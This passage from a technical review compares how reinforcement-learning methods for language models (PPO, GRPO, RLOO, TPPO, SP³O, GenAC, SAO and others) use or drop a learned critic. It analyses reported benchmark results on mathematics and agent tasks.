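| Llama3.2-3B | 78.2% | 78.9% | 78.1% | 76.4% |

Weighting by importance performed best for all three models and reversed weighting performed worst, which is fairly good evidence that it matters which tokens get the credit. But the gains over equal weights were only about one point, and only the gain for Qwen2.5-3B was statistically significant at the end of training. The weights also changed only the size of each token's credit, not its sign, whereas sampled values can give positive credit to a good step in a failed response.

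### The case for removing the critic

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that PPO solves problems that hardly arise when fine-tuning language models, and recommend RLOO instead. In robot control, the policy starts out random and noisy updates can ruin it. They expect noise to do much less damage to a language model, which is already competent and puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. They therefore see little reason to accept a critic's bias in exchange for less noise.

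They add that only the complete response earns a real reward, so one can treat the prompt as the only state and the response as a single action, without estimating values for partial responses. Removing the critic also saves memory, since PPO may need four models at once (the policy, its frozen starting copy, the reward model and the critic). It also eliminates settings that would need tuning, such as $\lambda$ and the critic's learning rate.

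They trained models of about 7 billion parameters on human preferences for summaries and dialogue. With PPO, the reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off did no harm. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's output to a reference text.

| Method | Learned critic? | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
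|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient with λ = 1 and no clipping | Yes | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| Whole response as one action, running average as baseline | No | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | No | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

Removing the critic (the change from the second row to the third) made a difference of only 0.3 to 3 points. Most of RLOO's lead over PPO came from simplifying the update while keeping the critic, and from comparing several responses to the same prompt, which requires generating more responses. These results suggest that removing the critic doesn't hurt performance, but they don't show that the critic was PPO's main problem.

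PPO's score of 32.0% is probably weak evidence about PPO in general. The PPO model's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong.

The argument from a strong starting model is most convincing for short responses like these. Chenchen Zhang calls equal credit for every token a crude approximation that works for shorter responses, but expects it to become less informative for agents. Zhang's survey cites a software engineering setup in which attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If one wrong command early in such an attempt made it fail, equal credit would penalize dozens of sound later actions just as much as the mistake.

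### PPO against GRPO on long reasoning

Li and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with GRPO by training two Qwen3 base models on the same mathematics problems. Responses could be up to 8,192 tokens long, and PPO used $\lambda=1$. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests and on six tests of general reasoning.

| Model and tests | Before training | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics | 17.95% | 37.60% | 39.26% |
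| 8B, mathematics | 23.58% | 48.50% | 47.91% |
| 4B, general reasoning | 19.26% | 51.95% | 56.44% |
| 8B, general reasoning | 38.21% | 64.38% | 64.91% |

In mathematics, the two methods have nearly equal average scores at both model sizes, and a different method leads at each size. The differences on some individual tests are larger. With the 4-billion-parameter model, PPO scored 8 points lower than the other method on MATH500 but 4.6 points higher on the 2026 AIME problems.

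We should expect a near tie if the critic mostly learns how hard each problem is, as the sampling audits suggest, because GRPO's group average contains the same information. When a prompt has an even chance of success, averaging the rewards of the seven other responses adds about as much noise as a critic that is off by 0.19.

The tie therefore shows that an ordinary critic isn't necessary for learning to reason at these sizes, and that its errors don't make PPO clearly worse than a method without one. Accurate values may still be useful, since PPO with a modified critic scored higher than both in the same experiments, as the next section describes. The tie also doesn't cover training with one response per prompt, where GRPO has no group to compare. The scores are averages over many sampled answers, but a second training run might easily change a difference of one or two points. Li and colleagues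 saw noticeable variation between runs in another of their experiments.

If critics judge whole problems well but steps poorly, one could use them only to judge whole problems. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the response as one action, as RLOO does, but subtracts a learned estimate of the prompt's value instead of a group average, so it needs only one response per prompt. The paper reports that this clearly outperforms PPO on mathematics tests and matches methods that sample a group. The gain over PPO is a little surprising, because at $\lambda=1$, PPO with a critic that estimated only each problem's difficulty would assign almost the same credit as SPPO. Either the PPO runs used a lower $\lambda$, or the critic's changing predictions within each response did more harm than good.

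## Experiments that repair the critic

With an ordinary critic, PPO doesn't clearly outperform GRPO, but a better critic might change that. Several research groups have kept the critic and changed how they initialize it, which prefixes they train it on, what form its predictions take, or how much computation it can do before predicting. Most of these changes raised average scores on mathematics tests by one to ten points, but it's less clear that more accurate value estimates caused the gains.

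### Pretraining and a separate λ

Yuan, Yue and colleagues proposed VC-PPO in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), a paper on PPO's failures with long chains of reasoning. As Shan and colleagues describe it, VC-PPO pretrains the critic before the policy starts to change. It also sets $\lambda=1$ in the critic's training target, so the critic learns from the actual outcome instead of its own earlier predictions. The policy's advantages can still use a lower $\lambda$.

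*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also pretrains the critic, and it sets the policy's $\lambda$ by the length of the response so that the final reward still counts toward the credit of early tokens in long responses. If $\lambda$ were $1-1/T$, for example, the reward's weight in the first token's credit would stay near 0.37 whether the response had 100 tokens or 10,000. VAPO also changes the clipping range, averages the policy's loss over tokens, samples several responses per problem and adds a loss that imitates correct responses. A gain from the full method therefore doesn't show how much the critic contributed.

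Other groups have since compared these methods with their own baselines. Shan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base three times each with VC-PPO and GRPO. VC-PPO averaged 50.85% on six mathematics tests and GRPO 49.96%. Every VC-PPO run beat every GRPO run, which would happen by chance one time in twenty if the methods were equally good, but the lead is less than a point. Wang and colleagues compared VAPO with ordinary PPO on seven tests. With the 4-billion-parameter base model, VAPO scored 32.0% and PPO 34.6%. With the 8-billion-parameter one, VAPO scored 37.6% and PPO 37.5%. Training responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, so VAPO may still help with longer ones. *Start Classifying* left out the length-dependent $\lambda$ because $\lambda=1$ worked best for the policy.

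Pretraining the critic brought no benefit in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), where Qi, Zhou and Lee trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for 1,500 iterations on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly 100% on so small a set, so a failure points to the optimization rather than the model's capacity. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.99 made DPPO, a variant of PPO, unstable again.

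The critic's learning rate can matter more than its starting point. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents to work in a computer terminal, reports test runs with a 27-billion-parameter model. The critic's explained variance was −39 when its learning rate was ten times the policy's, and +0.11 when it was twenty times. A score of −39 means the squared error was 40 times the variance of the returns, so always predicting the average return would have been far more accurate. If rewards were 0 or 1 and half the attempts succeeded, the typical error would be more than 3, even though returns can't exceed 1. Some critics may therefore look useless because they have barely trained, although 0.11 is still a low score.

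*EasyPPO* (2026) introduces noise-normalized regression, also to make critic training more stable. On a set of programming tasks with continuous scores, the critic's explained variance improved while the policy's reward kept rising. Training used only 200 problems, so the critic could have raised its explained variance by learning how hard each problem was.

### Training on a few positions in each response

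The standard critic trains on the same outcome at every token of a response. Li and colleagues proposed SP³O, which trains the critic at only three points in the response, at 30%, 60% and 90% of its length. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth point at 95%. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the policy's update doesn't change.

SP³O raised the average mathematics score from 37.60% to 45.57% with the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 48.50% to 50.51% with the 8-billion-parameter model. On general reasoning tests, it beat PPO by 7.3 points with the smaller model and 2.0 points with the larger one. SP³O also beat GRPO on all four averages.

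To measure the critic's errors within a response, Li and colleagues subtracted each response's average from both the predictions and the Monte Carlo values. The remaining squared error was lower for SP³O's critic than for PPO's, by 36% at 30% of the response, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. These reductions lower the typical error by about 20%, 6% and 11%. SP³O trains its critic at these same three points, so the figures don't show how much accuracy improved elsewhere. Li and colleagues also tested each critic on its own policy's responses, and one policy's values may be easier to predict than the other's.

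Li and colleagues give two reasons to expect an improvement. Using fewer positions limits the variance penalty to a few predictions, and spacing them further apart avoids many nearly identical updates from neighbouring prefixes. But their own test of different positions casts doubt on both reasons.

| Where the critic trains (4-billion-parameter model) | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Every token (PPO) | 37.60% |
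| Three random positions | 36.59% |
| 20%, 50% and 80% | 44.65% |
| 30%, 60% and 90%, without the extra late point | 44.10% |
| 30%, 60% and 90%, with the extra late point | 45.57% |

Three random positions in a 2,000-token response are usually hundreds of tokens apart, so they also avoid most of the overlap. They limit the variance penalty to three predictions too. If the two explanations were right, random positions should have produced much of the benefit, but they produced none. This result fits the earlier argument that the loss averaged over random positions is essentially the same as the loss over all positions.

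The fixed schedules must help in some other way. They may help by skipping the opening of the response, where the final outcome is often the noisiest label. Training on every token in the last 70% of each response would test this. Li and colleagues also found that using three, four or eight positions gave higher training rewards than using 16 or 64. Sixteen evenly spaced positions in a 4,000-token response are about 250 tokens apart, so overlap between neighbours seems unlikely to explain the drop from eight positions to 16. The rewards also varied noticeably between runs.

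Choosing positions by their share of the final length can bias the critic toward the outcomes of shorter responses. Suppose half of the continuations from a prefix succeed and finish at 1,000 tokens, while the other half fail and finish at 2,000. Each response supplies three training positions, but they are twice as close together in the short ones. A critic that treats nearby prefixes alike would then learn a value of about 2/3 instead of 1/2. The ordinary loss averaged over all tokens doesn't have this bias.

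The extra late point changed the policy's behaviour more than its accuracy. The share of repetitive responses was 18.33% without the point and 1.12% with it. Predictions near the end of a long response can apparently affect training a great deal, although the experiment compared only two variants.

### Adding up changes in log-odds

Wang and colleagues changed the form of the prediction instead. Their method, TPPO, starts from an identity for the true values. Write $V_t$ for $V(s_t)$, the probability of success at a prefix. The probability that the policy next writes token $a_t$ and eventually succeeds can be written in two ways, and so can the probability that it writes $a_t$ and eventually fails:

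$$\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,V_{t+1} = V_t\,P(a_t\mid s_t,\text{success}),$$

$$\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,(1-V_{t+1}) = (1-V_t)\,P(a_t\mid s_t,\text{failure}).$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the policy's probability. Taking logarithms then gives

$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} - \log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} = \log\frac{P(a_t\mid s_t,\text{success})}{P(a_t\mid s_t,\text{failure})}.$$

The log-odds, or logit, of $V$ is $\log\frac{V}{1-V}$. Each token adds to it the log of the ratio of that token's frequency among successful continuations to its frequency among failed ones. In the two-token example from earlier sections, the better token starts 90% of successful continuations and 10% of failed ones, so it adds $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ and raises $V$ from 0.5 to 0.9.

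TPPO's critic outputs one number $f_\phi(s_i)$ at every position and adds them up:

$$\hat V_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_\phi(s_i)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. The critic trains with cross-entropy on the usual final outcome, so TPPO needs no extra continuations or labels for steps.

The identity doesn't make the critic correct. Any sequence of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 can be written as a sum of log-odds changes, including a wrong or a flat one. What differs is how the critic learns. An output at one position affects all later predictions, so its gradient is the sum of all later errors divided by the response length:

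$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\ge i}\big(\hat V_t-R\big).$$

In a failed response where the critic predicts 0.5 throughout, the first output gets a gradient of 0.5 and the output halfway through gets 0.25. The signals are no longer identical, but they depend on each output's position and not on where the mistake was. The critic still has to learn what mistakes look like by comparing many responses.

The table gives the average scores on seven mathematics tests.

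| Model | Responses per problem | PPO | TPPO | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8 | 34.6% | 41.6% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8 | 37.5% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1 | 37.4% | 44.9% | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 54.0% | 64.1% | 10.1 |

On Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, TPPO scored 19.9%, PPO 16.3% and GRPO 19.0%. TPPO also beat PPO by an average of 7.0 points on five programming tests. Almost half of that lead comes from LiveCodeBench, where PPO lowered the model's score from 61.9% to 57.6% and TPPO raised it to 73.1%.

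Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately. Giving the standard critic a sigmoid and cross-entropy improved it, but it still did worse than TPPO. Summing the outputs helped only in combination with cross-entropy; with squared error, training deteriorated early.

### Treating the value as a classification problem

*Start Classifying* changed only the critic's output layer and loss, using a method called HL-Gauss. The critic predicts a probability distribution over 101 equal intervals between −0.1 and 1.1 instead of a single number. It trains with cross-entropy against a narrow bell curve around the outcome, spread over two or three intervals. PPO then uses the mean of the predicted distribution as the value.

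*Start Classifying* also tested simpler targets. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 256 answers per problem.

| Critic's target | Correct answers | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| A number, squared error | 15.88% | 38.48% |
| Success or failure | 15.50% | 45.67% |
| The nearest interval | 14.86% | 43.55% |
| The two nearest intervals | 17.55% | 45.00% |
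| Bell curve (HL-Gauss) | 18.74% | 48.06% |

These experiments used $\lambda=1$ and a 0/1 reward, so the critic was trained on only two targets, one for success and one for failure. Its best prediction is a mixture of the two, weighted by the probability of success, whichever kind of target it uses. All five versions should therefore reach practically the same values with unlimited data, and any real difference between them comes from how easily they train.

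Some of the difference may be chance. The interval closest to 0 is centred at about 0.001, so if both versions used the same 101 intervals, the two-interval target put 92% of its weight on the interval that the one-interval target used alone. The targets are almost identical, yet the trained models' averages differ by 2.7 points, nearly as much as HL-Gauss's gain of 2.9 points over the squared error. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because HL-Gauss also did better on every test in two other comparisons. It raised the average from 15.33% to 17.18% with Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 44.91% to 47.13% on questions that require searching for information.

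HL-Gauss also gave more accurate probabilities. On 7,680 prefixes from AIME problems, each with a reference value from 256 continuations, its Brier score (an average squared error for probabilities) was 19.4% lower than the ordinary critic's. The ordinary critic mainly overestimated prefixes that were likely to fail.

*Start Classifying* suggests that HL-Gauss improved the balance between credit for successes and credit for failures. On AIME 2024 problems, the ordinary critic gave correct responses an average credit of +0.23 and wrong ones −0.60, while HL-Gauss gave +0.46 and −0.47. But the two averages should be equal in size only if half the responses are correct. At a success rate of 25%, an exact critic's average credit for a success would be three times the size of its average for a failure. Advantage normalization also subtracts the batch average. After that, the overall balance depends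 only on the share of tokens in correct responses and not on the critic's predictions, though imbalances between individual problems can remain.

The same figures show that HL-Gauss was no better than the ordinary critic at separating correct responses from wrong ones. With $\lambda=1$, the average prediction is the outcome minus the average credit. So the ordinary critic predicted an average of 0.77 for correct responses and 0.60 for wrong ones, while HL-Gauss predicted 0.54 and 0.47. HL-Gauss seems to have corrected the overall level of the predictions more than the differences between responses.

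### A critic that reasons before it predicts

One pass through a network may be too little computation to predict the outcome of long reasoning. Shan and colleagues' method, GenAC, instead uses a language model that writes out its reasoning about a partial solution and then gives a score from 0 to 10, which is divided by 10 to get the value. The prompt also includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because the value of a partial solution depends on which model will continue it.

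Shan and colleagues first trained the critic to imitate assessments written by GPT-5. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on the frozen policy's responses, with a reward of $1-(R-\hat v)^2$, where $\hat v$ is its prediction. On average, this reward is highest when the prediction equals the true value. Finally, they trained the policy and critic together.

The table compares the pretrained critic with the standard critic from the sampling audits.

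| Test | Standard critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, problems like those in training | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| Squared error, MATH500 | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| Squared error, AIME 2024 | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| Squared error, science questions | 0.058 | 0.030 |
| Picks the best of 2 continuations | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| Picks the best of 4 | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| Picks the best of 8 | 20.4% | 33.2% |

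The reasoning critic did better on every measure, most clearly on problems unlike those in its training. Reinforcement learning on real outcomes mattered most. The untrained model had a squared error of 0.299, which fell to 0.137 after imitation and 0.051 after reinforcement learning. Skipping the imitation stage raised the final error only to 0.056. The description of the policy helped a little, since leaving it out raised the error to 0.058.

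The policy improved less. In a single run, GenAC averaged 51.90% on six mathematics tests, while VC-PPO averaged 50.85% across runs and 51.23% in its best run. GenAC led by more than three points on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, but was slightly behind VC-PPO's average on three of the other four tests.

Mathematically, these settings should produce a small gain. GenAC used $\lambda=1$, so its predictions served only as a baseline and its better ranking of continuations had no direct effect. At a prefix with an even chance of success, lowering the squared error from 0.067 to 0.053 reduces the average squared credit by about 4%, from 0.317 to 0.303.

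Shan and colleagues estimate that each iteration takes 2.1 times as much computation as PPO, compared with 4.3 times for VinePPO with four continuations per prefix. Late in training, when responses reach about 4,000 tokens, the critic assesses 33 segments per response. They estimate that training the critic on only a small sample of these assessments would reduce the computation to about 1.3 times PPO's.

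### Values without a separate network

*VIMPO* (2026), by Kang, Feng and colleagues, gets a value for each prefix from the policy. When training uses a KL penalty, a token's advantage under the optimal policy is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under that policy to its probability under the frozen starting model, minus the average of that logarithm over all possible tokens. VIMPO assumes the same relation holds for the policy in training, so the policy's probabilities imply an advantage for every token.

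A training loss pushes the sum of these advantages over a response towards the response's reward minus its group's average reward. This removes the critic, but each response still supplies only one label, for the total credit. VIMPO therefore also has to use similarities between responses to learn how to divide that total among the tokens.

### Does a more accurate critic explain the gains?

TPPO's gains are the largest, but its critic was only slightly more accurate about whether a step helped. In the frozen-policy audit, it agreed with the Monte Carlo direction of change 52.7% of the time, two percentage points more than a standard critic with the same loss. When policy and critic trained together, the difference grew to 6.8 points after 500 policy updates, mostly because PPO's critic had fallen to 45.9%, below chance, while TPPO's was again at 52.7%.

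The critic's outputs also seem too small to follow sharp changes. Wang and colleagues report that the log-odds changes averaged −0.0005 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0021. A mistake that lowers the value from 0.9 to 0.1 changes the log-odds by −4.4. Over a step of 30 tokens, that is about −0.15 per token, or about 70 standard deviations. If these statistics are typical, fewer than 2% of 2,000-token responses could contain such a predicted drop. The predictions for bare problems were also nearly constant, at about 0.49, so the critic must have moved gradually from a neutral starting point during each response.

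Wang and colleagues' stronger evidence for better credit relies on a measure that reveals little about the critic. They compared the sign of each critic's credit, $R-\hat V_t$, with the sign of a reference, $R-\hat V_{\text{MC}}$. From the second checkpoint on, TPPO's sign matched the reference 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's. But if a prediction lies strictly between 0 and 1, the outcome alone determines the sign of the credit. The reference has a different sign only when it is exactly zero, which happens when all 128 continuations had the same outcome as the original response. TPPO's score is therefore just the share of prefixes where at least one continuation had a different outcome.

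That share depends on the policy. Wang and colleagues also report the share of neighbouring points between which the Monte Carlo value changed at all, and the two shares should be closely related. The table shows how far TPPO was ahead of PPO on both.

| Policy updates | Lead in points with a measured change | Lead in agreement on the sign of credit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 13.8 | 15.3 |
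| 300 | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| 400 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 18.9 | 19.4 |

The two columns are nearly the same, so most of the apparent improvement in credit assignment probably reflects a difference between the policies. Under PPO, more prefixes had continuations that all succeeded or all failed.

This difference may help explain the higher scores. TPPO's policy kept more variety in its choices during training, and its gradients were smaller. A policy that settles on its answers too early stops producing the mix of successes and failures it needs to learn from. Noisy credit could cause a policy to settle early by pushing probabilities up or down for no good reason. A critic with steadier predictions might therefore help even if it rarely located a mistake. SP³O also made the policy's updates smaller and less variable.

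The ordinary critic can also predict values above 1 or below 0, which a sigmoid prevents. If it predicts 1.05 at a token in a correct response, that token gets negative credit, even with $\lambda=1$. Wang and colleagues' ordinary critic improved when they added a sigmoid and cross-entropy loss. This fits the idea that out-of-range predictions hurt the critic, though the change of loss could also have helped.

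Better estimates of each problem's difficulty are unlikely to explain TPPO's lead. GRPO gets such estimates from its group averages, and TPPO beat it by 6.2 and 7.4 points on the two base models. SPPO, which learns one value per problem, scored within about a point of PPO in the same runs. (This is also a much smaller gain than SPPO's own paper reports.)

The strength of the baseline matters too. Three of the papers report results for Qwen3-8B-Base trained with eight responses per problem and at most 8,192 tokens per response. The table gives the averages over the six mathematics tests that all three used. The figures for Shan and colleagues' GRPO and VC-PPO are averages of three runs.

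| Paper and training problems | GRPO | PPO or VC-PPO | Repaired critic | Gain over PPO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Polaris | 43.4% | 41.9% | 50.1% | 8.2 |
| Shan and colleagues, DeepScaleR | 50.0% | 50.9% | 51.9% | 1.0 |
| Li and colleagues, DAPO-Math-17k | 52.1% | 52.7% | 54.4% | 1.7 |

TPPO's gain over PPO is large only where PPO did badly. Ordinary PPO scored higher in Li and colleagues' experiments than TPPO did in Wang and colleagues', even though the two papers share six authors and used similar settings. The training problems differ, so this isn't a direct comparison of the methods. But it suggests that TPPO may have made up for a poor training run more than it raised the best score PPO can reach, and that its gain could be much smaller with better-suited problems or settings.

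The results for SP³O, TPPO, HL-Gauss and GenAC all come from the groups that proposed them. Their main tables don't show how much results vary between training runs. Shan and colleagues repeated only the GRPO and VC-PPO runs, whose averages varied by 0.7 and 0.8 points. If other setups vary by similar amounts, chance can't explain gains of seven or eight points, but it could explain a good part of GenAC's gain.

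The main experiments with all four methods used $\lambda=1$. If a critic tracked changes in value accurately, a lower $\lambda$ should work better because it reduces noise. Wang and colleagues also trained policies with $\lambda=0.95$ and, for whole segments, $\lambda=0$. TPPO still outperformed PPO in both cases, but this shows only that its critic was better than the ordinary one. To show that the critic was accurate enough to rely on, TPPO would have to do better with a lower $\lambda$ than with $\lambda=1$.

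## What developers report from large training runs

Most of the training experiments in the last two sections used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Developers of much larger models have also published reports, and they disagree on whether to keep the critic. These reports can show that a method worked in one system, but not how much the critic contributed, because the runs also differ in data, batch size and much else.

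### Why DeepSeek dropped the critic

DeepSeek introduced GRPO, which drops the critic, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a way to save training resources. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that the critic is typically as large as the policy. Dropping it therefore removes a second large network from training. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) adds that a critic is hard to train when only the last token receives a reward. Neither reason implies that a critic makes the trained model worse.

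*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. At each training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 problems. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to 65,536 later in the run. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. A very large model can therefore learn long reasoning without any estimate of which parts of its reasoning helped.

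DeepSeek also compared PPO with GRPO on MATH. PPO did much worse than GRPO when PPO's $\lambda$ was 0.95, but came close when it was 1. The drop at 0.95 is indirect evidence that the critic was inaccurate, because with that value the credit for most tokens depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions. PPO can therefore lose to GRPO simply because its users kept $\lambda$ at 0.95, a common value.

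### A large run that kept the critic

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, using ordinary PPO with $\lambda=1$ and no KL penalty. Each iteration used 64 responses to each of 128 problems. They updated the policy once per batch and the critic twelve times. The table compares their model with one that DeepSeek trained from the same base using its R1-Zero recipe. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

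| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, PPO | 48.1% | 92.2% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek's model, GRPO | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |

The scores are practically equal. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and with 16 answers to each, the sampling error could be as large as 2.3 points.

Hu and colleagues emphasize that Open-Reasoner-Zero needed only a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model. But its 1,200 steps used 8,192 responses each, or about 9.8 million in total, while R1-Zero's 10,400 steps used 512 each, or about 5.3 million. If DeepSeek used batches of a similar size for its 32-billion-parameter model, Open-Reasoner-Zero needed more responses than that model did.

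The choice of $\lambda$ mattered here too. With $\lambda=0.95$, the training reward rose more slowly and fluctuated. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, reports that PPO with $\lambda=1$ clearly beat GRPO in another project, Logic-RL. The survey also covers several projects that got good results with GRPO.

The conference version of *Open-Reasoner-Zero* reports that the critic learned to give repetitive text lower values, which made training more stable. In notes published alongside the project, Hu, Han and colleagues show the critic's prediction at each token of one bad, highly repetitive response.

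This finding is compatible with the audits, in which critics missed most changes within a response. Repetition should be unusually easy for a critic to learn to recognize, because it is visible in the text, lasts for many tokens and probably almost always ends in failure. Detecting it can still be useful. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 until a loop begins and 0.05 once it is under way. If the response fails, PPO with $\lambda=1$ gives the tokens before the loop an advantage of −0.5 and the looping tokens −0.05. GRPO would penalize thousands of looping tokens as heavily as the rest, even though the response was almost certain to fail by then.

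The critic probably did little to improve the estimate of each problem's difficulty, because the average of 64 rewards already estimates it with a standard error of at most 0.063.

### Why long agent tasks change the trade-off

An agent that repairs software may take hundreds of turns on one task, and some attempts take far longer than others. GRPO can't compute credit until every attempt in the group has finished. If attempts take 20 minutes on average and their durations follow an exponential distribution, the slowest of eight takes 54 minutes on average, so the average attempt waits 34 minutes. Asynchronous systems keep updating the policy during that wait, so the finished attempts come from an outdated policy. Some settings, such as learning from live users, allow only one attempt.

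With a critic, one attempt per task is enough, so a batch of 128 attempts can cover 128 tasks instead of 16 tasks with eight attempts each.

However, the critic's task gets harder. By an earlier section's estimate, detecting an error of 0.1 at a recognizable kind of prefix takes about 400 responses containing such a prefix. One batch in the Open-Reasoner-Zero run had 8,192 outcomes, but with 128 attempts per batch, collecting 400 such responses takes more than three batches even if every attempt contains one, and the policy changes in the meantime. Each attempt may also contain 100,000 tokens or more but have only one outcome. But test results and error messages can make the outcome easier to predict.

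### One attempt per task with a critic

In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) chose this option and called their method SAO. They pretrained the critic on a lot of data and updated it twice for every policy update. They also froze its attention layers, because those layers had made its training unstable. To handle outdated attempts, SAO ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated it.

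They trained the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with a Python tool and on software repair. The table compares SAO with GRPO under the same rule for ignoring tokens. The middle row presumably shows single attempts with a critic trained without the changes. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT | IMOAnswerBench | SWE-bench Verified |
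|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 8 attempts per task | 93.5% | 70.8% | 84.0% | 70.0% | 27.0% |
| Single attempts, ordinary critic | 94.2% | 71.5% | 86.7% | 71.3% | – |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | 88.3% | 74.0% | 29.8% |

On the four mathematics tests, SAO leads GRPO by an average of 4.0 points. About a third of this lead comes from switching to single attempts with an ordinary critic, and the rest comes from changes to the critic's training. The first third isn't due to the critic alone, since single attempts also make batches more varied and reduce waiting. The critic also doesn't seem to be what kept training stable. Without the rule for ignoring tokens, GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and VAPO, which has a critic, collapsed after about 90.

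Two further tests changed only how the critic trained, so they come closer to isolating its effect. Updating the critic once per batch instead of twice lowered the score by 2.3 points on AIME 2025 and 5.0 on BeyondAIME. Training all its layers, including attention, lowered the scores by 6.7 and 0.3 points, respectively. These drops suggest that a better-trained critic helps the policy. But which change lowered the score more depends on the benchmark, and 6.7 points on AIME 2025 is only two problems, so chance may move these scores by several points.

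For the policy, SAO sets $\lambda = 1-1/(1.5\,l)$ for a response of $l$ tokens, instead of $\lambda=1$. The final reward keeps at least 51% of its weight at every token, however long the response is. The rest, up to 49%, is spread over the critic's predictions at later tokens. An error at one position therefore has little effect, but an error that persists across thousands of tokens can bias the credit.

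Between an agent's actions, the environment returns text that the policy didn't write. SAO skips this text when it computes credit, and compares the critic's prediction at the end of one action with its prediction at the start of the next. This removes the critic's predictions inside the returned text, but the text still affects credit, so Hou and colleagues are only partly right to describe the method as filtering out the randomness of the environment. For example, if a command returns a passing test and the critic's prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the command still gets credit for the rise.

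Hou and colleagues also tried giving all the tokens in a turn the same credit. After 400 steps, the model scored 85.8% or 87.3% on AIME 2025, depending on how they computed the turn's value, compared with 89.8% when each token got its own credit. They conclude that finer credit helps. However, they also changed the formula for $\lambda$ to count turns instead of tokens, so the comparison doesn't test the finer credit alone.

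### When the agent summarizes its own history

A long task can fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write a summary when this happens, then continue from the summary and the last few turns. They kept a critic for two reasons. Summarizing makes the length of attempts vary even more, which lengthens the wait for a group to finish. Attempts at the same task also continue from different summaries, and a critic can account for these differences, while a group average ignores them.

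GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, scored 66.4% on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified when trained with CompactionRL and 61.8% when trained with a method based on GRPO. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a computer terminal, the scores were 26.2% and 21.3%, respectively. The paper presents these leads as evidence for training with a critic.

Another result from the same experiments makes this doubtful. CompactionRL normally gives every token equal weight in the policy's loss. Without this weighting, it still had its critic but scored 60.0% and 21.3%, no better than the GRPO-based method on either test. The critic therefore didn't produce the lead by itself, though it may help in combination with the right weighting.

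CompactionRL also assigns credit to a summary without using the critic's most useful prediction about it, which comes when the agent resumes from that summary. If the summary omits an important file path, a good critic should predict a lower chance of success at that point. But CompactionRL treats each stretch between summaries as a separate segment and puts the final reward at the end of every one, so the prediction at the start of the next segment never affects the summary's credit.

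The method then multiplies each segment's credit by $\lambda^N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens the agent writes in later segments. For example, if $\lambda$ is $1-1/45{,}000$ and the agent writes another 60,000 tokens, the earlier segment keeps 26% of its credit. Li, Hou and colleagues acknowledge that this only approximates GAE over the whole attempt, and say the exact calculation would slow training. Removing this step lowered the two scores by 3.4 and 3.7 points, so how distant rewards are treated matters even with a critic.

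### Single attempts without a critic, and groups with one

Developers can also train on single attempts without a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) subtracts an average reward taken across different prompts, and claims to be the first to show that single attempts without a critic scale to long asynchronous runs and large models. *SPO++* (2026) lists other options, including a frozen model that predicts the chance of success from the prompt alone.

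An average across prompts adds noise because it can't adjust for each prompt's difficulty. In the earlier example with success rates of 80% and 20%, a critic that predicted only each task's success rate would lower the average squared credit from 0.25 to 0.16. Developers have to weigh this moderate reduction against the memory and computation that a critic needs.

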